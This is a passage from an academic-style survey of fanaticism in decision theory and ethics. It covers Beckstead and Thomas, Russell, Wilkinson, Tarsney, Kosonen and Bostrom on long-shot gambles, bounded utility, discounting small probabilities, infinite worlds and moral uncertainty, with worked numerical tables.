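The other arguments concern people whom the agent cannot help or harm. They come from an objection to the view that we should judge outcomes by average quality of life. On that view, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their welfare affects the average. Critics find this absurd. Beckstead and Thomas show that timid theories have a similar problem even if they count total rather than average welfare.

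Suppose again, for illustration, that the utility of n happy lives is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which never reaches 1. Option X gives a 50 per cent chance of creating a trillion lives, and option Y gives a 1 per cent chance of creating ten. Ten other people exist in a distant galaxy if and only if X would succeed. Neither option affects them or the probability that they exist.

| | 50% | 1% | 49% | Expected utility |
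|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, nearby lives only | 10¹² | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Y, nearby lives only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| X, with the distant lives | 10¹² + 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Y, with the distant lives | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.51 |

X is far better if the agent ignores the distant galaxy, but Y is better if the agent includes it, because ten distant lives bring utility to 0.999 in the circumstances where X succeeds, and a trillion more add less than a thousandth. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory reverses some ranking like this, including cases where one option offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability.

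The reversal in the table depends on *uncertainty* about the distant lives. If the agent knew that ten people lived there, X would still be better, because adding ten lives to every outcome divides each outcome's distance from 1 by 1,024 and leaves the order unchanged. Under the general principle that Wilkinson calls Background Independence, adding the same known value to every outcome of two prospects does not change their ranking. Anyone who rejects this principle faces the Egyptology objection in its most severe form, because the right choice today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

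The problem remains even if we accept Background Independence. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of people is no better than saving one person for certain, and the agent is very unsure how much value the distant past contained. For any threshold of total value, the certain rescue lifts the world to that threshold only if the rest of the world falls less than one life short of it. The long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so from almost anywhere below it. If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, the long shot is more likely to make the difference at every threshold, so it stochastically dominates the certain rescue. The agent must then prefer the long shot because of uncertainty about people who died thousands of years ago. For a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, a width of about a million lives is enough in this case.

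Wilkinson considers the Indology objection stronger still. Here the agent is uncertain how much value the Indus Valley Civilisation of 3300 to 1300 BCE contained, and years of archaeology would remove that uncertainty. Whatever the archaeologists found, the agent would then add the same known value to both options, and by Background Independence the long shot would be no better than the certain rescue. The agent knows this in advance but must rank the long shot higher until the research is complete. Wilkinson finds it irrational to refuse a judgement that one knows one would make whatever the research showed.

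### The same principles turned on the fanatic

Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that the general principles behind these arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism. The reversal in the table is troubling because we expect Separability to hold. Separability says that adding the same unaffected prospect, even an uncertain one, to two options should not change which is better. But Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, which very few decision theorists would give up.

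Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts this finding and illustrates it with the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Two happy lives result if heads comes on the first toss, four if it comes on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Prospect H runs this gamble if a second fair coin lands heads and creates nobody if it lands tails, while prospect T does the opposite. H and T give the same chances of the same results, so they are equally good. Suppose that a distant galaxy will also contain whatever H produces.

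- Adding this to H doubles the prize if the coin lands heads and leaves nothing if it lands tails. The total is 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.
- Adding it to T runs the gamble exactly once however the coin lands. The total is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.

T is now better than H, because it replaces a half chance of nothing with a half chance of two lives. But the two were equally good before, and the same thing was added to both.

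Russell concludes that intuitions about remote lives are not to be trusted. Fanatics can instead adopt a restricted version of Separability that covers only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. This version is consistent with stochastic dominance, and it still supports finite fanaticism if we add what Russell calls Compensation, the premise that enough improvement far away can always make up for a loss nearby, and vice versa. But the thought that distant events are irrelevant has nothing to do with how many outcomes a prospect has, so Russell doubts that anyone could justify the restriction. This is a fair objection to the general principle, but it does less to explain away the table, which has only three columns. Preferring a 1 per cent chance of ten lives to a 50 per cent chance of a trillion, because of people in another galaxy, looks like a mistake whatever happens in infinite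 gambles. Wilkinson maintains that the Egyptology argument's premises can be defended with some care. Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) continued the debate in the January 2025 issue of *Ethics*, which had published Wilkinson's original defence.

Russell's answer to the Indology objection uses a gamble that every fanatic has to recognise, which Beckstead and Thomas construct from any finite payoff x₀. By finite fanaticism, there is a payoff x₁ so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain. Likewise, a 1/4 chance of some payoff x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, a 1/8 chance of some payoff x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on. The generalised St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃, and so on without end. It is at least as good as the 1/4 chance of x₂ alone, so it is better than x₁. It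 is also at least as good as the 1/8 chance of x₃ alone, so it is better than x₂. The same reasoning applies to every later payoff, so the gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes.

Fanaticism violates what Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible outcomes. For a fanatic, some gambles are better than any payoff they could yield. Given two separate gambles of this kind with identical odds, a fanatic would exchange any winnings from the first for an unplayed ticket to the second. The principle therefore ranks the second ticket above the first, even though the two are equally good. The argument does not use expected value theory, so fanatics cannot avoid the result by adopting another theory of risk.

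If the second gamble's prizes are made slightly larger, it stochastically dominates the first and is therefore better. But suppose you could learn the second gamble's result before choosing. Every possible result is a finite payoff, and the unplayed first gamble is better than any of them. A fanatic must therefore rank the second gamble higher while knowing that they would not do so after learning its result. Wilkinson called this same pattern irrational in the archaeologist. Under Russell's principle of Negative Reflection, if one prospect is not better than another given any possible answer to some question, it is not better before the question is answered. Together with stochastic dominance, this principle implies that finite fanaticism is false. The Indology objection relies on both principles, so fanatics cannot use it in this general form.

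Defenders of fanaticism can fall back on the Sure Thing Principle. In Russell's version, if two prospects are equally good supposing an event does not happen, they must rank overall as they do supposing it happens. This principle rules out predictable changes of mind on learning the answer to a question only when the question has finitely many possible answers, so it is compatible with fanaticism. Combined with Background Independence, stochastic dominance, Compensation and a mild assumption about which prospects are comparable, it implies fanaticism about goods, harms, or both.

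The scale in the table, 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, satisfies Background Independence and gives utility a ceiling. But if the scale is extended to miserable lives, counted as negative values of n, utility has no floor. One such life gives −1, two give −3, three give −7, and ten give −1,023. Someone who uses this scale is never fanatical about happy lives, but will accept any fixed loss to avoid a minute chance of enough misery.

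Russell calls the situation unstable because the sweeping principles count against fanaticism but cautiously restricted versions of them support it. If we hold transitivity and stochastic dominance fixed, the positions compare as follows.

| Position | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Accept finite fanaticism | Separability, Negative Reflection and prospect-outcome dominance |
| Reject it but keep Negative Reflection | Background Independence or Compensation |
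| Reject it, and its counterpart for harms, but keep the Sure Thing Principle | Background Independence, Compensation or the comparability assumption |

Anyone who rejects finite fanaticism must also be timid, and must either give up Scale Independence or accept extreme sensitivity to small differences in probability. Giving up Compensation is strange because it would mean that there can be a limit to the value a galaxy can hold, so that no improvement there could make up for a large enough loss here.

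### Can anyone always refuse the long shot?

The deathbed case compares a certainty with a tiny chance, but real decisions rarely do. For example, giving to a project that reduces the risk of human extinction might raise humanity's chance of survival from 50 per cent to very slightly more, while the alternative is to improve a few lives however things turn out. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people who dislike fanaticism dislike it here too, so their view should cover small changes to any probability. The resulting view, which Tarsney calls General Anti-Fanaticism, requires that, for some fixed improvement and some small probability, you always prefer making the improvement in every outcome to shifting that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one.

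Tarsney proves that this is inconsistent with three very weak principles.

- Acyclicity: if you prefer B to A, C to B, and so on up to Z, you do not prefer A to Z.
- Minimal dominance: you prefer a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain.
- No best outcome: every outcome could be at least a little better.

A version with three equally likely states shows how the proof works. The numbers are years of happy life, and the fixed improvement is one extra year.

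| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P₁ | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each row adds a year in every state, then takes away four years in one of them. Suppose an agent considers a probability of 1/3 small enough that a sure extra year outweighs losing four years with that probability. The agent then prefers P₁ to P₀, P₂ to P₁ and P₃ to P₂. But P₃ gives three years for certain and P₀ gives four, so by minimal dominance the agent also prefers P₀ to P₃, which makes its preferences cyclic. A probability of 1/3 is not negligible, but the proof works for any probability above zero if there are enough states. A parallel proof for harms replaces the principle that there is no best outcome with the principle that there is no worst one.

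An agent who disregards only differences below 10⁻¹⁵ would need at least 10¹⁵ steps to complete the cycle. Tarsney grants that this makes the problem less serious, since an exploiter would have to arrange a very long series of trades. But no ranking from best to worst can represent the agent's preferences. Tarsney thinks acyclicity is the only one of the three principles that anyone might seriously consider giving up.

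This shows only that nobody can consistently favour the sure improvement in *every* case, which is much weaker than fanaticism's claim that a large enough prize always justifies the gamble. To derive even a weak form of fanaticism, Tarsney has to replace acyclicity with transitivity and add completeness, the requirement that an agent can rank any two prospects. In that weak form, small shifts in probability only sometimes outweigh a sure improvement. A theory with bounded utility satisfies this condition and still implies that one should refuse the devil's last ticket.

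Someone who cannot decide between the two sides may still be pushed towards fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who divides their confidence among several theories of value, each with its own utility function, and who uses expected utility to handle uncertainty about both the theories and the facts. If this person also accepts any ranking that all the theories share, a theorem of John Harsanyi's implies that their overall utility is a sum of the theories' utilities, each given a positive weight. If one of those utilities has no upper limit, neither does the sum. Even 1 per cent confidence in a reckless theory then makes the person reckless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may count against using expected utility for moral uncertainty. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have proposed instead that people follow whichever theory they find most credible. That avoids the problem,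 but someone 51 per cent confident in a timid theory and 49 per cent confident in a reckless one would give the reckless one no weight.

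## Proposed escapes and what they cost

An opponent of fanaticism who accepts the drawbacks of timidity still has to say how people should choose. The most familiar answer is bounded utility, which keeps the utility of every outcome below a fixed ceiling.

### A ceiling on utility

If utility is capped at 1, even for infinite payoffs, and getting nothing has a utility of 0, then a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of an infinite payoff has an expected utility of at most 10⁻¹⁶. Any certain good with a higher utility is better, provided that infinite payoffs have no lexical priority. Capping utility doesn't require denying that value adds up, because utility can level off as value grows, reflecting aversion to risk in value itself.

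Some well-known forms of risk aversion do not prevent fanaticism. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which Beckstead and Thomas consider the best-defended alternative to expected utility, a cautious person transforms the probabilities so that bad outcomes weigh more. Suppose the transformation squares them, so that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize counts as one in a trillion. A prize with a million times the utility makes up for that, so the theory is still fanatical unless there is a ceiling on utility.

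The ceiling causes trouble even at ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options that depend on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years bring utility very close to the ceiling, the other 70 orders of magnitude add almost nothing. The extra second of misery lowers utility by more than that, so A is better. With a utility function that rises more slowly, the same problem arises at larger numbers, because under any ceiling all happiness beyond some point counts for less than that second. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes the reverse problem for utility that also has a floor, where an even chance of one more lollipop can outweigh an even chance of a vast number of additional unhappy lives.

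Kosonen also shows that people who add up welfare and then bound its utility will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some. For example, suppose a total of n years of happy life has a utility of 1 − 2^(−n/10). Under prospect X, a coin flip decides whether two people both get 11 years or both get nothing. Under Y, it decides which of them gets 10 years and which gets nothing. Each person has an even chance of 11 years under X and of 10 under Y, so X is better for both. But Y has the higher expected utility, because it produces 10 years in total for certain, with a utility of 0.5, while X has an expected utility of 0.39.

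Bounding utility also creates a preference for some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records of a happy past. One policy modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are true. Another gives similar benefits to a few people, and only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the upper bound on utility that the first policy adds almost nothing, so the second may rank higher. Tarsney points out that, for the same reason, someone with bounded utility who expects a very good future may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain.

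In an infinite universe, a ceiling on the value of the world as a whole brings back paralysis. Bostrom considers a law of diminishing value, under which each further unit of good or bad adds or subtracts less value. Suppose a world with G units of good and H units of bad has the value G/(G + 1) − H/(H + 1). In a canonically infinite world both fractions equal 1, so the value is 0 whether someone feeds a city or destroys one. An agent who gives some probability to the world being finite can still tell the two acts apart, since the infinite case adds the same amount to the expected value of each. But the wrongness of genocide then depends on that probability, however small cosmological evidence eventually makes it. Bostrom found this dependence hard to accept in the extended decision rule (EDR), and the same objection applies here.

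### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should do this, and the philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that we may. Kosonen records some suggested thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. Under any of these thresholds, Pascal could keep his wallet, because he gave the mugger only one chance in 10 quadrillion.

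The simplest version of the rule depends on how finely one divides outcomes. Suppose the devil offers ten happy years with probability 1/2. Those years could go in countless ways, each with a probability below the threshold. The offer is worth accepting if they are treated as one outcome, but worthless if they are listed separately. To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas formulate a version called tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. An agent orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the extremes up to a small probability at each end, and compares the expected values of what remains, using the extremes only to break ties. The many versions of the ten years are adjacent in this ordering, so dividing them makes no difference. A tiny chance of an infinite payoff lies in the upper tail, so a certain finite good beats it.

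A rule that ignores probabilities below a threshold treats nearly identical chances very differently. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below it is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it, even though the two probabilities can differ by only a few trillionths of a per cent. Above the threshold, the rule is still fanatical, since it ranks a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff above any finite good for certain. A vague threshold might make the change less abrupt, but some very small probabilities would still be clearly above it.

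Tail discounting also fails to resolve the gamble that Bostrom used to introduce the fanaticism problem. In that gamble, destroying a million species raises the probability of infinite good from 0.2 to 0.2 + 10⁻¹⁶. An outcome with a probability of 0.2 is too likely to fit within the discounted tail, so the difference of 10⁻¹⁶ still counts and, if infinite value has lexical priority, decides the choice. Tarsney similarly points out that, when stakes are finite, a tail discounter will sacrifice as much as anyone else who maximises expected value to reduce a 0.5 risk of extinction by a tiny amount.

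A rule that handles these cases has to ignore small *differences* in probability. Tarsney describes one such rule, quantile discounting, which compares two prospects percentile by percentile. It favours the safer option when the riskier one is better over only a tiny range of percentiles and the safer one is better over a large enough range. In Bostrom's example, the destructive act is better over a range of 10⁻¹⁶ and worse wherever the outcome is finite, so the agent feeds the city. But the rule leads to a cycle of preferences like the one in Tarsney's table of happy years.

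Small probabilities also add up across people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success. Under Buffon's threshold, every operator should ignore that chance and avoid the small sacrifice of trying, although together they would almost certainly succeed. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve as a group, but then what each should do depends on how many others face the same choice, even if those others are far away.

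Bostrom also objects that no threshold for ignoring small probabilities works. Any threshold high enough to exclude infinite worlds would also require engineers to ignore the risk of a core meltdown at a particular nuclear reactor, because the world is more likely to be infinite than that reactor is to melt down.

Ignoring small probabilities does not cure *paralysis*, because paralysis requires only a serious chance that the world is infinite. Fanaticism also requires a chance that one's act changes how much infinite value there is. It could be almost certain that the universe is infinite while the chance that a donation creates a new infinite population remains far below the chance of a reactor meltdown. A rule that ignored very small changes in probability could therefore count the meltdown but ignore the new population. The rule would still need a way to compare acts in a world that is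 infinite anyway, such as adding up the differences location by location, and it would produce cycles in its ranking of acts.

### Leaving infinite worlds out

A blunter rule is to ignore every world that contains infinite value, however probable. Bostrom calls this "infinity shades". An agent who follows this rule maximises expected value over finite worlds only, which prevents both paralysis and fanaticism.

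Bostrom's Research Council case shows how the shades can lead a council to fund the weaker of two applications. The council must choose between two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to explore a theory on which the world is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge group a theory on which it is finite. Research on a true theory does more good than research on a false one, and by ordinary standards the Oxford application is slightly stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that each theory has a probability of 0.5. Funding Oxford is worth 110 units if its theory is true, funding Cambridge is worth 100 if its theory is true, and funding research on a false theory is worth nothing. The Oxford grant then has an expected value of 55 and the Cambridge grant 50. With the shades on, the council disregards every world in which the Oxford theory is true, and so treats the Cambridge theory as certain.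 The Oxford grant is now worth nothing and the Cambridge grant 100, although the council has learned nothing about physics. Unlike the asteroid and mugger cases, a real committee might face this decision.

Bostrom's remedy counts only the effects an act causes, and the only possibility it ignores is that those effects have infinite value. The council can then fund Oxford, because either grant would have finite effects even in an infinite universe. But the rule sometimes requires an act that does good without raising the total value of the world, which is awkward for someone who judges acts by that total. Both versions also fail when an act is likely to produce infinite value, because someone with a 99 per cent chance of giving everyone endless happiness would have to ignore that benefit.

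### Counting one's copies as a single agent

An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many exact copies of each person, all facing the same choices. Under the approach Bostrom calls "class action", an agent evaluates what all the copies do together. If one of them saves a drowning child, so do the rest, and infinitely many children survive.

The total value of a canonically infinite world is still undefined, so the approach needs another measure. Bostrom suggests value density, the average value per unit of space and time, which rises by a finite amount if evenly spread copies of a person all save a child. But this measure makes the arrangement of people matter in itself. In an infinite hotel where one guest in three is happy, the guests could swap rooms so that two in every three rooms have happy occupants. This would double the density without making anyone happier.

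Class action still gives infinite value priority, but it changes which acts have infinite stakes. Under this approach, saving the child affects infinite value in a likely and fairly well-understood way. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance that some neglected project creates an infinite population no longer automatically outweighs saving the child, which has a far higher chance of producing an infinite good. Sensible choices in an infinite world full of copies may well resemble those in a finite one.

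The gain disappears if some infinities are larger than others. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, though both are infinite. If a world could contain a larger infinity of value, and larger infinities have lexical priority over smaller ones, the slightest chance of the larger infinity outweighs all the children the copies save. Bostrom calls this form of the problem "especially malignant". He suggests wearing shades only for the higher infinities, which should distort fewer decisions because ordinary acts are less likely to be closely connected with them.

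It is also unclear whether the copies' choices belong in the calculation. One person's decision is evidence of what the copies will do, but it does not cause them to do it. A follower of causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so they would need a separate moral reason to judge the copies' acts together.

### Permission to refuse

All these rules are meant to determine which option is better. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should instead hold that rationality often leaves this open, so that an agent may have no preference between a sure good and a long shot. In the earlier table, P₀ gives four happy years for certain and P₃ gives only three. Suppose an agent begins with only one preference, for P₀ over P₃, and treats each choice as a commitment. The agent may trade P₀ for P₁ and then P₁ for P₂. Those trades commit the agent to ranking P₂ at least as high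 as P₀, and therefore above P₃, so the agent refuses to trade P₂ for P₃. This avoids both the cycle and the sure loss, but it makes choices depend on history. Someone who had never owned P₀ or P₁ could trade P₂ for P₃ without inconsistency.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) offers a complete theory of this permissive kind, on which an option is permissible if and only if no alternative stochastically dominates it. The rule applies, for example, to a choice between a certain finite good x and a gamble that yields an infinite payoff with probability p and nothing otherwise.

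| | Chance of at least x | Chance of more than x |
|---|---|---|
| x for certain | 1 | 0 |
| Infinite payoff with probability p | p | p |

If p is between 0 and 1, each option does better in one column, so neither dominates and the agent may choose either. Bostrom's galactic calamity also becomes optional, because it slightly raises the chance of infinite good while making the finite outcomes worse. But a 0.9 chance of heaven still dominates a 0.1 chance of the same heaven.

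On its own, the theory permits too much, such as choosing a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney makes it stricter by adding background uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains. If that uncertainty is wide enough and extreme totals are not too improbable, an option with higher expected value dominates its rival, as the long shot did in the argument about the distant past. Options whose advantage depends on a tiny probability need much wider uncertainty to dominate.

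Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve whose tails shrink exponentially, with width ρ, and let F(t) be the probability that the background falls short of t. A long shot with probability p of an infinite payoff is at least as likely as saving one life for certain to bring the world's total up to t if F(t − 1) ≥ (1 − p)F(t). In the lower half of the curve, F(t − 1)/F(t) equals e^(−1/ρ), and higher up it is larger. The condition therefore holds for every t, and the long shot dominates, exactly when e^(−1/ρ) ≥ 1 − p. For small p, this requires a width of at least about 1/p lives, or v/p if the certain option saves v lives.

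If p is 10⁻¹⁶, the agent may therefore save the one life unless the width is at least about 10¹⁶ lives. For any given width, some finite good is large enough that the agent may refuse the gamble to secure it, so infinitarian fanaticism is false on this theory. But a person who doesn't know whether the universe contains 10²⁰ people or 10³⁰ could easily have a width above 10¹⁶, and would then have to let someone die for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of infinite value. Kosonen notes that stochastic dominance sometimes requires fanatical choices for this reason. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world contains finite value, because there are no totals to compare if it is canonically infinite.

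Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* supports the ordinary view that a tiny chance of enormous value does not always beat a sure thing. Barrett argues that some objections affect only the less plausible moderate theories and that the others are problems for fanatics too. The coin toss with the extra second of misery is an objection of the first kind, because it counts against bounded utility while tail discounting gives the sensible answer. Exploitation is an objection of the second kind. Tail discounters can pay for something they could have kept for free, because combining gambles can push a probability below the threshold. But Kosonen shows that fanatics have the same problem, because they would swap any St Petersburg winnings for an unplayed ticket. A fanatic who holds a slightly improved ticket would later pay $100 to swap the winnings for an unplayed one, and, foreseeing this,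 pays $50 in advance to prevent the offer. Barrett's defence is weaker against the jump at the threshold, which is a problem for tail discounters but not for fanatics.

### Doubt about moral theories

If you settle on bounded utility, you will probably keep some confidence in its unbounded rivals. Beckstead and Thomas apply a theorem of Harsanyi's to this situation, and the theorem relies on a Pareto premise with two parts. If every theory in which you have some confidence ranks A at least as high as B, you must not prefer B. If one of those theories also ranks A strictly higher, you must prefer A. The second part gives each of these theories positive weight in your overall utility.

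An unbounded theory can determine which option is better, however small its weight. Suppose that saving n lives has a utility of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ on one theory, which has a weight of 1, and a utility of n on a second theory, which has a weight of one in a million. Saving one life for certain then has a combined utility of just over 0.5. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving n lives has at least 10⁻²⁶ × n from the second theory alone, so it is better once n exceeds about 5 × 10²⁵. People who accept expected utility usually also accept the dominance principles that lead from this result to infinitarian fanaticism.

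The theorem covers only theories that rank prospects by expected utility, so it doesn't apply to someone divided between fanaticism and tail discounting. Others can reject the assumption that doubts about morality should work like doubts about facts. Brian Weatherson, for example, might say there are no interesting rules about how preferences should reflect moral uncertainty. Gustafsson and Torpman's "My Favourite Theory", the proposal to follow the most credible theory, gives up the Pareto premise. For example, someone may mostly believe in utilitarianism but have some confidence in a theory that also values equality. If two outcomes contain the same total welfare but one distributes it more equally, a person who follows My Favourite Theory must be indifferent between them, even though one theory ranks the more equal outcome higher and neither ranks it lower.
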